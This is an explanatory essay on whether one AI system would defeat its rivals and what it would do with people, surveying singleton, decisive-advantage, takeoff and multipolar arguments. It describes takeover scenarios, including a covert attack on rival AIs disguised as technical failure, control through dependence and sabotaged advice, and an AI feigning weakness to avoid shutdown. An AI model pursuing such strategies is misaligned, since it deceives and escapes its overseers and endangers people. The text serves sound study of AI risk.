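# Whether one AI system would defeat all others, and whether people would then be in its way

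## What it means for one AI system to win

For two decades, writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence have discussed a contest among AI systems that ends with one of them in charge. In the usual account, several developers build systems that approach and then surpass human ability. One of these becomes a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, before the others do. It uses its lead to disable or take over its rivals, and from then on it decides what happens on Earth. People are then either an obstacle to its plans or of no use to it. Other writers expect several such systems to coexist, or expect people to lose their place in the world without any one system winning.

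The story combines three separate questions: whether competition among advanced AI systems would leave only one, how fast that would happen, and what the winner would do with people. Someone could expect a single winner to emerge slowly over decades, or a very fast race to end in a standoff, and in either case expect people to fare well. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI could permanently disempower humanity without a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant system, because the combined power seized by many systems could be enough.

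The answers do affect one another, though. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that few people believe a single AI project will dictate the future. She adds that their disagreement is often really about speed, because they doubt that one project could become more capable than the rest of the world in under a month.

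### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom also supplied the usual word for the end state, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. No independent power may lie within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if space colonies outside its control could threaten it.

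A singleton need not be an AI. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts cases with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if one moral code spread so widely that its followers could enforce it on everybody else, the values and the people who hold them would together be the agency. A singleton can contain many independent agents with clashing aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go unnoticed. All these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

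Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, so knowing that one exists would not be enough to know how people fare under it. He argues separately that one will more likely than not form eventually, and that a good one would have advantages.

A lead big enough for one AI system to win is called a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defines this, as Grace reports it, as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The level needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) sets a stricter test, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure against every possible move by its opponents.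 A system that could conquer the world but could not stop every reprisal would pass Bostrom's test and fail Takahashi's.

Having such an advantage is different from using it, and both can be hard to judge even in hindsight. In the comments on Grace's notes, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year it had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The disagreement remains unresolved because the United States never tried.

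Writers on AI describe the number of winners with terms from international relations, where a world is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two or more than two centres of power (EA Forum, 2021). In writing on AI, "multipolar" often covers any number above one. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar when a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar when several do, whether they cooperate or fight. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), adds the condition that in a multipolar outcome none of the systems can destroy or control the others. Without this condition, an apparent balance might be an early stage of one system's victory. The dissertation requires the balance to last for a significant time but does not claim it would last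 forever.

Usage varies. Takahashi uses "multipolar" only for a world in which one system could still gain a decisive advantage but treaties, politics or the other systems prevent it. If technical limits rule out any such advantage, he calls the result an ecosystem of interdependent agents. The terms also overlap, because Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers both an AI system that ends up as the sole power and a group of superintelligent systems that bind themselves to common rules and can enforce them.

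Arguments about speed use three more terms. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, though writers define its start and end differently. For Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, it begins when a power-seeking general AI comes into existence and ends once that AI is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which may be well short of superintelligence. The lag is how long the second system trails the first, measured in their model from the start of one takeoff to the start of the next. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with defending, and they express both as lengths of time.

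In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI makes itself better at improving AI. Takahashi distinguishes two forms. In the inward form, a system rebuilds its own physical infrastructure, which expands its lead exponentially. In the outward form, it gains control of most of the world's computing resources.

### What counts as one system

How many AI systems are left at the end depends on how one counts them. A single model can run in millions of copies at once, and one could count models, running instances, or groups that share a goal, and get a different number each time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of an imaginary agent called Claude 6.1-Agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. These could be counted as one agent or seventeen. Counting is even harder when agents change over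 time. If developers gradually replace the agent's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and its instructions, the old agent may at some point cease to exist, and there is no agreed way to tell when.

In a contest over control, it makes sense to count competitors by their goals. Bostrom (2012) similarly suggested in *The Superintelligent Will* that, for some purposes, final values may be a better way to tell apart software agents that can duplicate themselves, swap memories and download skills than bodies, memories or abilities are. Counted this way, an AI system is a model together with all its running copies and any successors that pursue the same goals, and it is one competitor however many machines it runs on. Models with different functions can also form one system. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its strategic planning with several specialised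 models. One predicts earnings, another generates plans, and a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. Together the models pursue the company's long-term earnings, although none of them does so alone.

Copies of a model with identical weights can still have different goals, as when each negotiates for a different customer. Wu holds that the parts of an AI have the same interests as the whole, so betrayal will never happen. That is true by definition if one counts AIs by their goals. Whether copies of a real model would share goals is an empirical question, and the little evidence so far is mixed. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), language models played a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Telling a model that it was playing against itself raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others, and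 the researchers could not say with confidence why.

A model's idea of what it is may affect whether it sides with its copies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compared models with different conceptions of themselves. When a copy would not help with the task, unmodified models approved copying their own deployment 15% of the time and never approved copying an unrelated one. Models that identified with something that can exist in many places at once, such as their parameters or their lineage, were more inclined to copy themselves and treated any one instance as dispensable. Models that identified with the single running instance favoured their own copies by only 11 percentage points, compared with 15 for the unmodified models. These small choices by language models are far from a struggle for control among superintelligences, but they are a reason not to assume that copies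 form a team.

Even copies with the same goals face physical limits on acting as one. Takahashi points out that a system spread over a distance cannot make joint decisions faster than signals travel between its parts. He also cites a theorem from distributed computing that when the links between machines fail, the machines cannot guarantee both that their information agrees and that they will respond. He concedes that waiting for repairs often solves the problem. But in a fast conflict there may be no time to wait, and the copies would act for a while on different information.

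An AI system that designs a more capable replacement has to pass on its goals, which is the same problem its own developers faced. Carlsmith notes that the replacement could turn out misaligned even if its designer's objectives were not at fault. If the replacement has different goals, it counts as a new competitor and may defeat the system that built it.

### Owners and their systems

Competition between AI systems with goals of their own is different from AI companies competing for customers or states competing for military and economic strength. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes corporations or nations that cannot agree on a shared system and so may each build one to represent their interests. Systems with different values would then compete. As long as each system does what its owner wants, one system defeating the rest would mean that some people had beaten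 others.

Once AI systems have their own goals, their owners' rivalries are a poor guide to who is on whose side. Systems from two hostile companies might cooperate, and a system might win while the company that built it loses everything. A monopoly in the AI market is also not enough to make the outcome unipolar. Grace describes a company that sells versions of its AI to many organisations and modifies each for the buyer's goals. The AI would be everywhere, and its instances together might be far more capable than the rest of humanity, but they would be acting on behalf of much of society and would not form a strategic unit.

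Whether a system works for its owner depends on whether it is aligned, meaning that its goals fit what people want. Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has made a mistake, whereas one that skilfully pursues something its designers never intended is misaligned. Many kinds of misalignment would not threaten anyone's control of the world. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies power to town A but not town B. The definition of alignment doesn't specify whose wishes count, so a system perfectly faithful to an aspiring dictator could also win.

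The worry about control comes from instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any further aim. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A system built to calculate the digits of pi would not aim to rule anyone, but it could calculate more digits with more computers and none if it were switched off. Carlsmith treats the link between misalignment and power-seeking as an empirical claim about a wide range of systems, and training might in principle break that link. Bostrom cautions that the reasoning is much harder to apply when an agent may face other powerful agents, as it would in a contest between AI systems.

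### In the way, or not needed

Claims that a winning system would do away with people draw on two different ideas. People might be a hindrance, meaning that they can obstruct the system, for instance by switching off its machines or building it a rival. Or they might be unnecessary, meaning that they add nothing the system wants. Either can be true without the other. Someone cooking dinner doesn't need the neighbour across the street, but the neighbour isn't a hindrance. A plumber working under the kitchen sink is in the cook's way, but the cook needs him to get the water running.

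A winner that merely doesn't need people has no reason to feed or protect them, but also no reason to attack them. If people obstruct it, it has a reason to act against them even while it depends on their work, though that dependence limits how far it can go without losing work it needs. In the worst case Wu describes, AI systems at first find people useful and keep them as slaves. Later they need nobody and do not care if famine or disease wipes people out. They also eliminate anyone who gets in their way.

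An aligned winner would be different because its goals would include people doing well. People would be necessary to those goals, however little work they did. They could still hinder the system, for example by ordering it to stop halfway through something that would have helped them.

People can also be in the way without resisting. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources", and the land and energy that people use could serve other purposes too. Active resistance is a problem for a system that is still trying to win or whose hold is insecure. A system with a decisive advantage in Takahashi's strict sense, over people as well as other AI systems, could counter anything they tried. People would then be in its way only by using things it wants, or because monitoring them would take some of its resources.

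## The case that one system would defeat its rivals

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, made the argument that later writers built on. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

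His argument leaves open whether one machine or a hundred would go through the explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued for one in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Evolution built human brains, and people then built science and industry, but nobody used science to redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be able to redesign itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny change in how many further fissions each fission sets off determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. He thought growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. He expected an explosion to take weeks or hours.

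At that speed, the second project would still be near its starting point when the first one finished. Yudkowsky also doubted that rivals could catch up by borrowing, because what one AI had learned would be hard to transfer to an AI with a different design. Later developments have weakened this part of his case. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that when a company sells access to its model, others can train their own models on the output. It adds that the Chinese developer of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on training techniques from American companies.

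### A six-month lead

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, made the case for a single winner less dependent on a takeoff of hours or weeks. He defines takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to what he calls strong superintelligence. If that takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. At speeds in between, either could happen. He thinks the important question is how far apart the projects are when they finish takeoff, rather than how many are in takeoff at the same time.

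Bostrom's argument relies on what he calls the crossover, the point at which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than its project and the rest of the world put together. People do most of the work of improving the system at first, but its own share grows as it becomes more capable. He expects especially fast growth just after the crossover, because each gain in ability adds to the effort that produces the next.

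In his example, a system needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before the follower.

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches human level | Is six months short of human level |
| 6 | Is three months short of the crossover | Reaches human level |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Is six months short of the crossover |
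| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Is three months short of the crossover |
| 15 | Has been superintelligent for three months | Reaches the crossover |
| 18 | Has been superintelligent for six months | Reaches strong superintelligence, if nobody has stopped it |

The lag is six months in every row, but the gap in ability widens. In month 6 both systems are somewhere around human level. In month 12 one is a superintelligence, while the other still relies on outsiders for most of its improvement. By then, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, the leader would also have passed the point where it is as capable as all of human civilisation. Bostrom concludes that the leader could disable the competing project and make its lead permanent. He compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap opens up once the one in front starts down the other side.

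The result depends more on the last three months, from crossover to superintelligence, than on the length of the whole takeoff. With these figures, the leader becomes superintelligent before the follower reaches its own crossover whenever the lag is longer than three months. If the lag were one month, the follower would be two months past its crossover when the leader became superintelligent, and would become superintelligent a month later. Even a clear head start doesn't let the leader defeat the follower unless it is longer than an attack takes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model centres on this comparison.

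The leader also has to keep its lead until the crossover. Bostrom accepts that copying helps followers, but he doesn't think the benefit always grows as they fall further behind. A follower far enough back may not understand the leader's methods or have the technology to use them. The leader may also be able to sabotage the follower's work or stop leaks. Large human organisations suffer from bureaucracy and find it hard to keep secrets, but an AI system's parts needn't have interests of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

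Governments could interfere too. Bostrom expects a state to nationalise any project on its territory that seems close to takeoff, and says a powerful state might steal or destroy one abroad. The danger to the leader would be greatest before the crossover, when its system is still too weak to protect itself. He also thought intelligence agencies might miss the signs, since in 2014 they didn't seem to be looking very hard. If a state seized the leading project, it would take over the lead, and there could still be a single winner.

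### Why an AI might use an advantage that a state would not

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would give up its monopoly and an international agency would control nuclear technology. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The monopoly ended before either force or agreement had created a single global authority.

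Bostrom argues that an AI might act differently from people and states because it might lack several things that restrain them. One is that they tend to value each additional gain less than the one before. A state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. A system that valued every extra acre as highly as the last would be indifferent to that gamble and would accept any better odds. People also follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefits, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. They hesitate when they can't foresee the results, with some reason, since revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might foresee the results more clearly.

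Members of a human conspiracy also have to fear each other. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone, but a single unified agent would not face this risk.

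These reasons show only that an AI might not share the restraints that hold people back. A system with modest goals, or with firm prohibitions that survived its training, could hold back much as the United States did. The point about conspiracies also assumes that a system's copies have the same goals, and experiments in which language models played against themselves have not settled whether they do. Bostrom claims only that a superintelligence with a large enough advantage would be more likely to use it than people would be.

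His remaining argument, about cost, also applies to people. Conquering the world with atomic bombs in the 1940s would have been horrifying and ruinously expensive. A government that could safely disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anybody, would be far more tempted. A big enough lead could therefore produce a single winner even if the AI were no more ambitious than its owners.

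### When the takeoff is slow

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued that one AI project could get far enough ahead to defeat its rivals even in the scenario that many people who doubt there will be one winner expect. In that scenario, AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and many projects trade with one another and steal one another's technology. Kokotajlo believed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those thirty years, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. Technology companies often have leads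 of that size, and he thought an AI project could keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

Kokotajlo argued that the leader would only need to keep more secrets than its rivals, in reply to the objection that it would have to innovate faster than all of them combined. Suppose ten projects make ten discoveries each in a year, and all but one publish theirs. The secretive project can use all one hundred discoveries and the others can use only ninety, although it made no more than any of them. If more ideas also mean faster research, its advantage will grow.

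A few months later he found a mistake in the argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is "decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example of the ten projects, the hoarder is ten ideas ahead and the others publish ninety a year, so its lead is about six weeks. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the same ten ideas give it a lead of about four days, and it would need a hundred secret ideas to stay six weeks ahead.

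Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If public discoveries account for 90% of the leader's progress, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. He wrote that his original argument was wrong, though he still believed that short leads would be enough in a fast-moving period and that such leads are common. He also thought a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. In a later comment, he predicted that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because spying and leaks may not speed up as much as the technology.

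Kokotajlo's correction also affects Bostrom's example, in which the lag never changes. In the comments on her notes, Grace observed that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A six-month lead could therefore be much shorter by month 9. After the crossover, the leader produces most of its own progress, so public discoveries do less to close the gap. Bostrom's argument is strongest if the lead lasts until the crossover.

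### Attacking the rivals

A leader still has to turn its advantage into control. It could attack its rivals, outgrow them, or make them depend on it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that an attack would work the "dominance doctrine". It traces the belief through writings by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, among others.

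1. AI systems take over most or all of the work of AI research, so progress no longer waits for human experts.
2. Better systems do better research, and the gap between the leader and everyone else widens at an increasing rate.
3. The leader's AI designs new weapons and defences. These might include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.
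4. The leader forces every other AI programme to stop, by threats or by a strike, and prevents anyone from starting again.

Shortages of chips or electricity could delay the early part of this sequence. AI might ease these shortages by designing better chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also argues that better software could plausibly keep AI progress accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed the same.

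People who hold this doctrine usually think of the winner as a country, and they assume the country would stay in control of its superintelligence. If it didn't, the winner would be the AI system itself.

Victory by attack requires, above all, that AI research accelerate so sharply inside one project that nobody else can keep up. A leader only slightly ahead might have better drones and hackers, but it would be unlikely to be able to counter every nuclear submarine. Physical weapons also take time to manufacture, even if a superintelligence can design them in an afternoon.

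A smaller advantage might be enough if the opposition is divided. Readers of Grace's notes discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men each time defeated a state of millions. Others replied that European diseases had done much of the damage and that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy and somehow in charge at the end. If he is right, the leading AI would need a smaller technological edge, but it would also need people to fight for it and rivals who failed to unite.

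### A silent war with one survivor

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, imagines an extreme form of attack. An AI system discovers a rival and hides from it. It maps the rival's processors, network connections and backups, including machines that aren't connected to the internet. Once it can reach all of them, it strikes, and the war could be over in seconds. Hacked industrial robots, drones and unwitting human helpers destroy whatever it can't reach through a network. The attacker makes the damage look like an ordinary technical failure, so the researchers who built the rival never learn of the attack.

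The essay calls this outcome a near certainty, which would require all of the following to be true:

- At least one system wants to eliminate its rivals, because someone built it to or because it works out that this would help with its other goals.
- That system is also the most capable, or at least finds the others before they find it.
- It can locate every copy of its rivals and knows when it has found the last one.
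- It can carry out the physical part of the attack as quickly as the digital part.
- The other systems can't detect an attacker, defend themselves against it or join forces to punish it, so they have to strike first as well.
- The people running the data centres don't work out what happened, and don't simply rebuild what they lost.

Any one of these could fail. The essay concedes that permanent destruction is hard to guarantee, and that the winner might have to spend a long time suppressing and watching for hidden copies, which would give others time to notice. It also argues that whoever builds a system to hunt other systems must make it the most advanced, since otherwise it couldn't do its job, but the builders might not be able to.

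On trust, the essay argues that a single hostile system forces every other system to attack first. It cites the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent. States' fear of one another did drive that spread, but the result was several nuclear powers, none of which has destroyed the rest. The hypothesis is also very hard to test, because the essay's proposed evidence is advanced AI projects that fail for no apparent reason, and it also says the attacker would disguise those failures as normal ones. Bostrom's case for a single winner doesn't depend on a silent war, so it could still hold if this argument fails.

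### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might win without attacking anyone. Forethought asks whether the country with the best AI could grow until the rest of the world's economy was tiny compared with its own. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, and if two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, and growth may accelerate. In Forethought's simplified model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the largest economy also grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

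Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. To outgrow them instead, it would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks it could plausibly reach that share, and estimates that a rise comparable to Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

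Breaking off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought considers a sudden break that cuts everybody's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It might never have to break off trade, because the threat would let it bargain for terms that preserved its lead.

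Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can skip the hard work of discovery, as Japan and China did when they caught up in the twentieth century. The leader's own companies would also spread its technology by selling it. If an American superintelligence told German workers how to build robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought expects such an effort mainly from an alliance united against authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs. It concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop copying.

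This route depends most on preventing copying, and an AI system might do that better than a country could. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could get hired. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a long enough head start in the intelligence explosion ("Years definitely, months maybe"), if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

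According to the discussion of Grace's notes, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it take over. Forethought considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

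Resources in space could add to a lead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would have a far larger economy than any confined to Earth. Forethought thinks space resources would more probably make an existing advantage permanent than make a country dominant, unless a modest advantage on Earth were enough to claim nearly everything beyond it.

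A leader whose economy outgrew all others would have the means to defeat its rivals or buy their cooperation, but they would remain until it did one or the other. A country with 1% of world output and some nuclear missiles could still cause terrible damage. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead.

### Becoming indispensable

The robots in the German factories could also give the leader control over the people using them. Suppose an AI system sells expert work so cheaply that businesses, armies and rival AI developers come to rely on it. They stop training their own experts and stop using weaker systems. The leading system now writes their software, checks their security and plans their production. It could then stop a competitor by withholding its services or deliberately giving slightly worse advice. Forethought raises part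 of this possibility, but leaves open whether American companies could buy up most of the world's physical capital over time, or instruct their AIs not to help foreign customers copy new technology.

AIs might gain control of governments in the same way. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a corporation gaining power over the United States through lobbying and activism improved by technology, and perhaps "some skullduggery", rather than through war. By then, AIs that the corporation built or bought would already have taken it over. He argues that comparing the sizes of groups can mislead, because small groups often gain control of larger ones. A commenter on Grace's notes gives the example of the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and disrupted coordination among the officers who opposed it.

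The leader can't control customers through dependence if they can buy from someone else. Forethought notes that a single supplier of AI labour could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if there were several suppliers, the German factories might keep most of the gains. Control through dependence also requires the leader to sell to everybody, whereas to outgrow them it would avoid selling to them. Customers could study and copy what they buy, so the leader would have to sell the work while keeping the method secret.

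The copies it sells must also stay loyal to one another when their customers' interests conflict. Otherwise the leader is like the company in Grace's example, whose AI is used everywhere but doesn't act as one competitor.

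## The case that several systems would last

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, also expects machines to overtake people at nearly every mental task. But he doesn't expect one project to take over the world, because he thinks the necessary discoveries will be too many and too widely shared.

### Thousands of small insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) begins with an imaginary company that Hanson calls UberTool. Its engineers have tools good for improving one another. They plan to keep improving these tools in secret until the company's costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

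Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson doubted it would have made much difference even if Engelbart could have seen modern software. Engelbart already had the big ideas, but useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

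Hanson thinks intelligence improves in the same way. Notes of a conversation with him, published by Open Philanthropy (2016), record his view that complex systems such as software, economies and probably the brain get better through many small changes rather than a new central design. A team that makes an improvement usually sells it, which pays for the team's next project and lets other people build on the result. A team that keeps its work secret gives up that income. Kokotajlo's secretive project partly avoids this problem because it can use everything its rivals publish, but his correction showed that the resulting lead might be short.

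Hanson therefore replies to the intelligence explosion argument that better software helps people write better software outside the leading project as well as inside it. He guessed that a system would need about 60 doublings in capability to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. To do that in a week, as in the scenario he attributed to Yudkowsky, it would have to double about every three hours. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) adds that one small team would have to become better at innovation, theft or some mixture of the two than everybody else combined, including all the other AI teams. Very fast progress across the whole world would not be enough.

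Yudkowsky replied that competitors differ in how quickly they can turn what they produce into improvements in themselves. He thought this explained why humans took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains in design and have only four times the volume, yet people are far more powerful. An AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware, and could also redesign its own software. Hanson thinks instead that small differences between human and chimpanzee brains allowed people to pass on what they learned, and that this sharing explains most of their advantage. He also sees better hardware and software as parts that developers can buy and sell.

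Their disagreement is partly about facts. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson's view could be changed by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, or by evidence that human brains differ in important design features from those of other primates. Language models partly support each side. One general design, trained on huge amounts of text, now does work that Hanson expected to require thousands of good modules. But several companies have such models and copy one another's methods, and this copying matters more than the modules do to how many systems would win.

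Hanson also argues from economic history. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and if past trends continue, he expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply, objects that past trends are no guide to the effects of a new kind of event. Old growth figures could help someone guess how the economy would grow after surviving a 100-megaton bomb, but not whether it would survive. This objection weakens Hanson's forecast but gives no positive reason to expect one winner.

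### Services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes AI systems as products that perform services, in contrast to the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its own goals. AI research also consists of tasks, so developers could automate it piece by piece, for instance with one service that writes code and another that tests new training methods. Progress would accelerate across a network of developers and tools, without any single system having to rewrite itself. Creating new services could become a service as well. Somebody could still build an agent with long-term goals, but it would be one product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on it.

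If Drexler is right, Bostrom's crossover might never arrive, because no system would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else put together. Hanson finds the same pattern in business, where new ideas may bring a firm large gains in its own industry but usually don't apply far outside it. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giants that ran everything. He compares this to the common expectation that wars naturally end with one empire ruling the world, and neither outcome has happened so far.

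An AI system that can learn almost any job is less confined to one industry than a firm with a better way of making steel. A discovery that improved its reasoning could help it in chemistry, finance and war at once. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) observes that AI companies compete mainly to build the most powerful general-purpose model, and that the standard tests rank individual models.

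Specialised services could also all work for the same owner or goal, like the models in Carlsmith's imaginary company, and would then be a single competitor. Drexler's services would produce a lasting multipolar outcome only if different owners controlled them, or could at least replace a supplier that turned against them.

### Nearly equal neighbours

Christiano expects AI to improve along a fairly smooth curve. He thinks that before anyone has a system that could defeat the rest of the world, many others will have systems almost as good and be using them in business, research and defence. He accepts that a sophisticated enough AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

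Christiano does allow that power could jump suddenly if the value of different resources changed abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly went from a small part of the world economy to most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. If the change were slow, others could respond by investing in AI research too. He thinks an abrupt and unexpected change is not very likely, and that people could make it less likely by communicating clearly about what was coming.

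However, gradual progress may not be visible to everyone. A company can improve a system step by step in private and then surprise its competitors. An AI system might also pretend to be weaker for a year if it expected people to switch it off once they knew what it could do. The rest of the world would then prepare for a less capable system than the one that existed.

Yudkowsky had a further reason to doubt that an explosion would happen at a moderate pace. He imagined an AI whose processors perform two billion operations per second, one after another. If the explosion took fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> operations, it would be over in less than a week. If it took more than 10<sup>19</sup>, it would last more than a century. He thought the number was unlikely to fall between those two, and that any AI improving slowly would lose to one improving quickly. He called this a naive version of the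 argument. It fits current systems badly, because a language model needs an enormous number of operations to produce each word, and developers spend months training its successor.

Even with smooth progress, several systems would last only if the gaps between them were small. In Bostrom's example, the system six months ahead could win even if both improved without any sudden jump. Christiano's argument works if the second system is close enough to the first to resist it whenever it becomes dangerous.

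### Slow rounds of improvement

The number of times a leader can improve itself before its rivals catch up depends on how long each improvement takes. If training a successor takes three to six months, a project with a six-month lead can train one or two. The same lead would make the first system 64 times as capable as the second if ability doubled every month, but only twice as capable if it doubled every six months.

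Diminishing returns would shrink the difference further. If each doubling takes longer than the one before, a six-month lead gives a smaller and smaller advantage. Language models give some reason to expect this, since developers have had to multiply computing power for each further equal reduction in prediction errors. It's less clear how prediction errors relate to the ability to do research or win a conflict, and small reductions in error might bring large gains in both.

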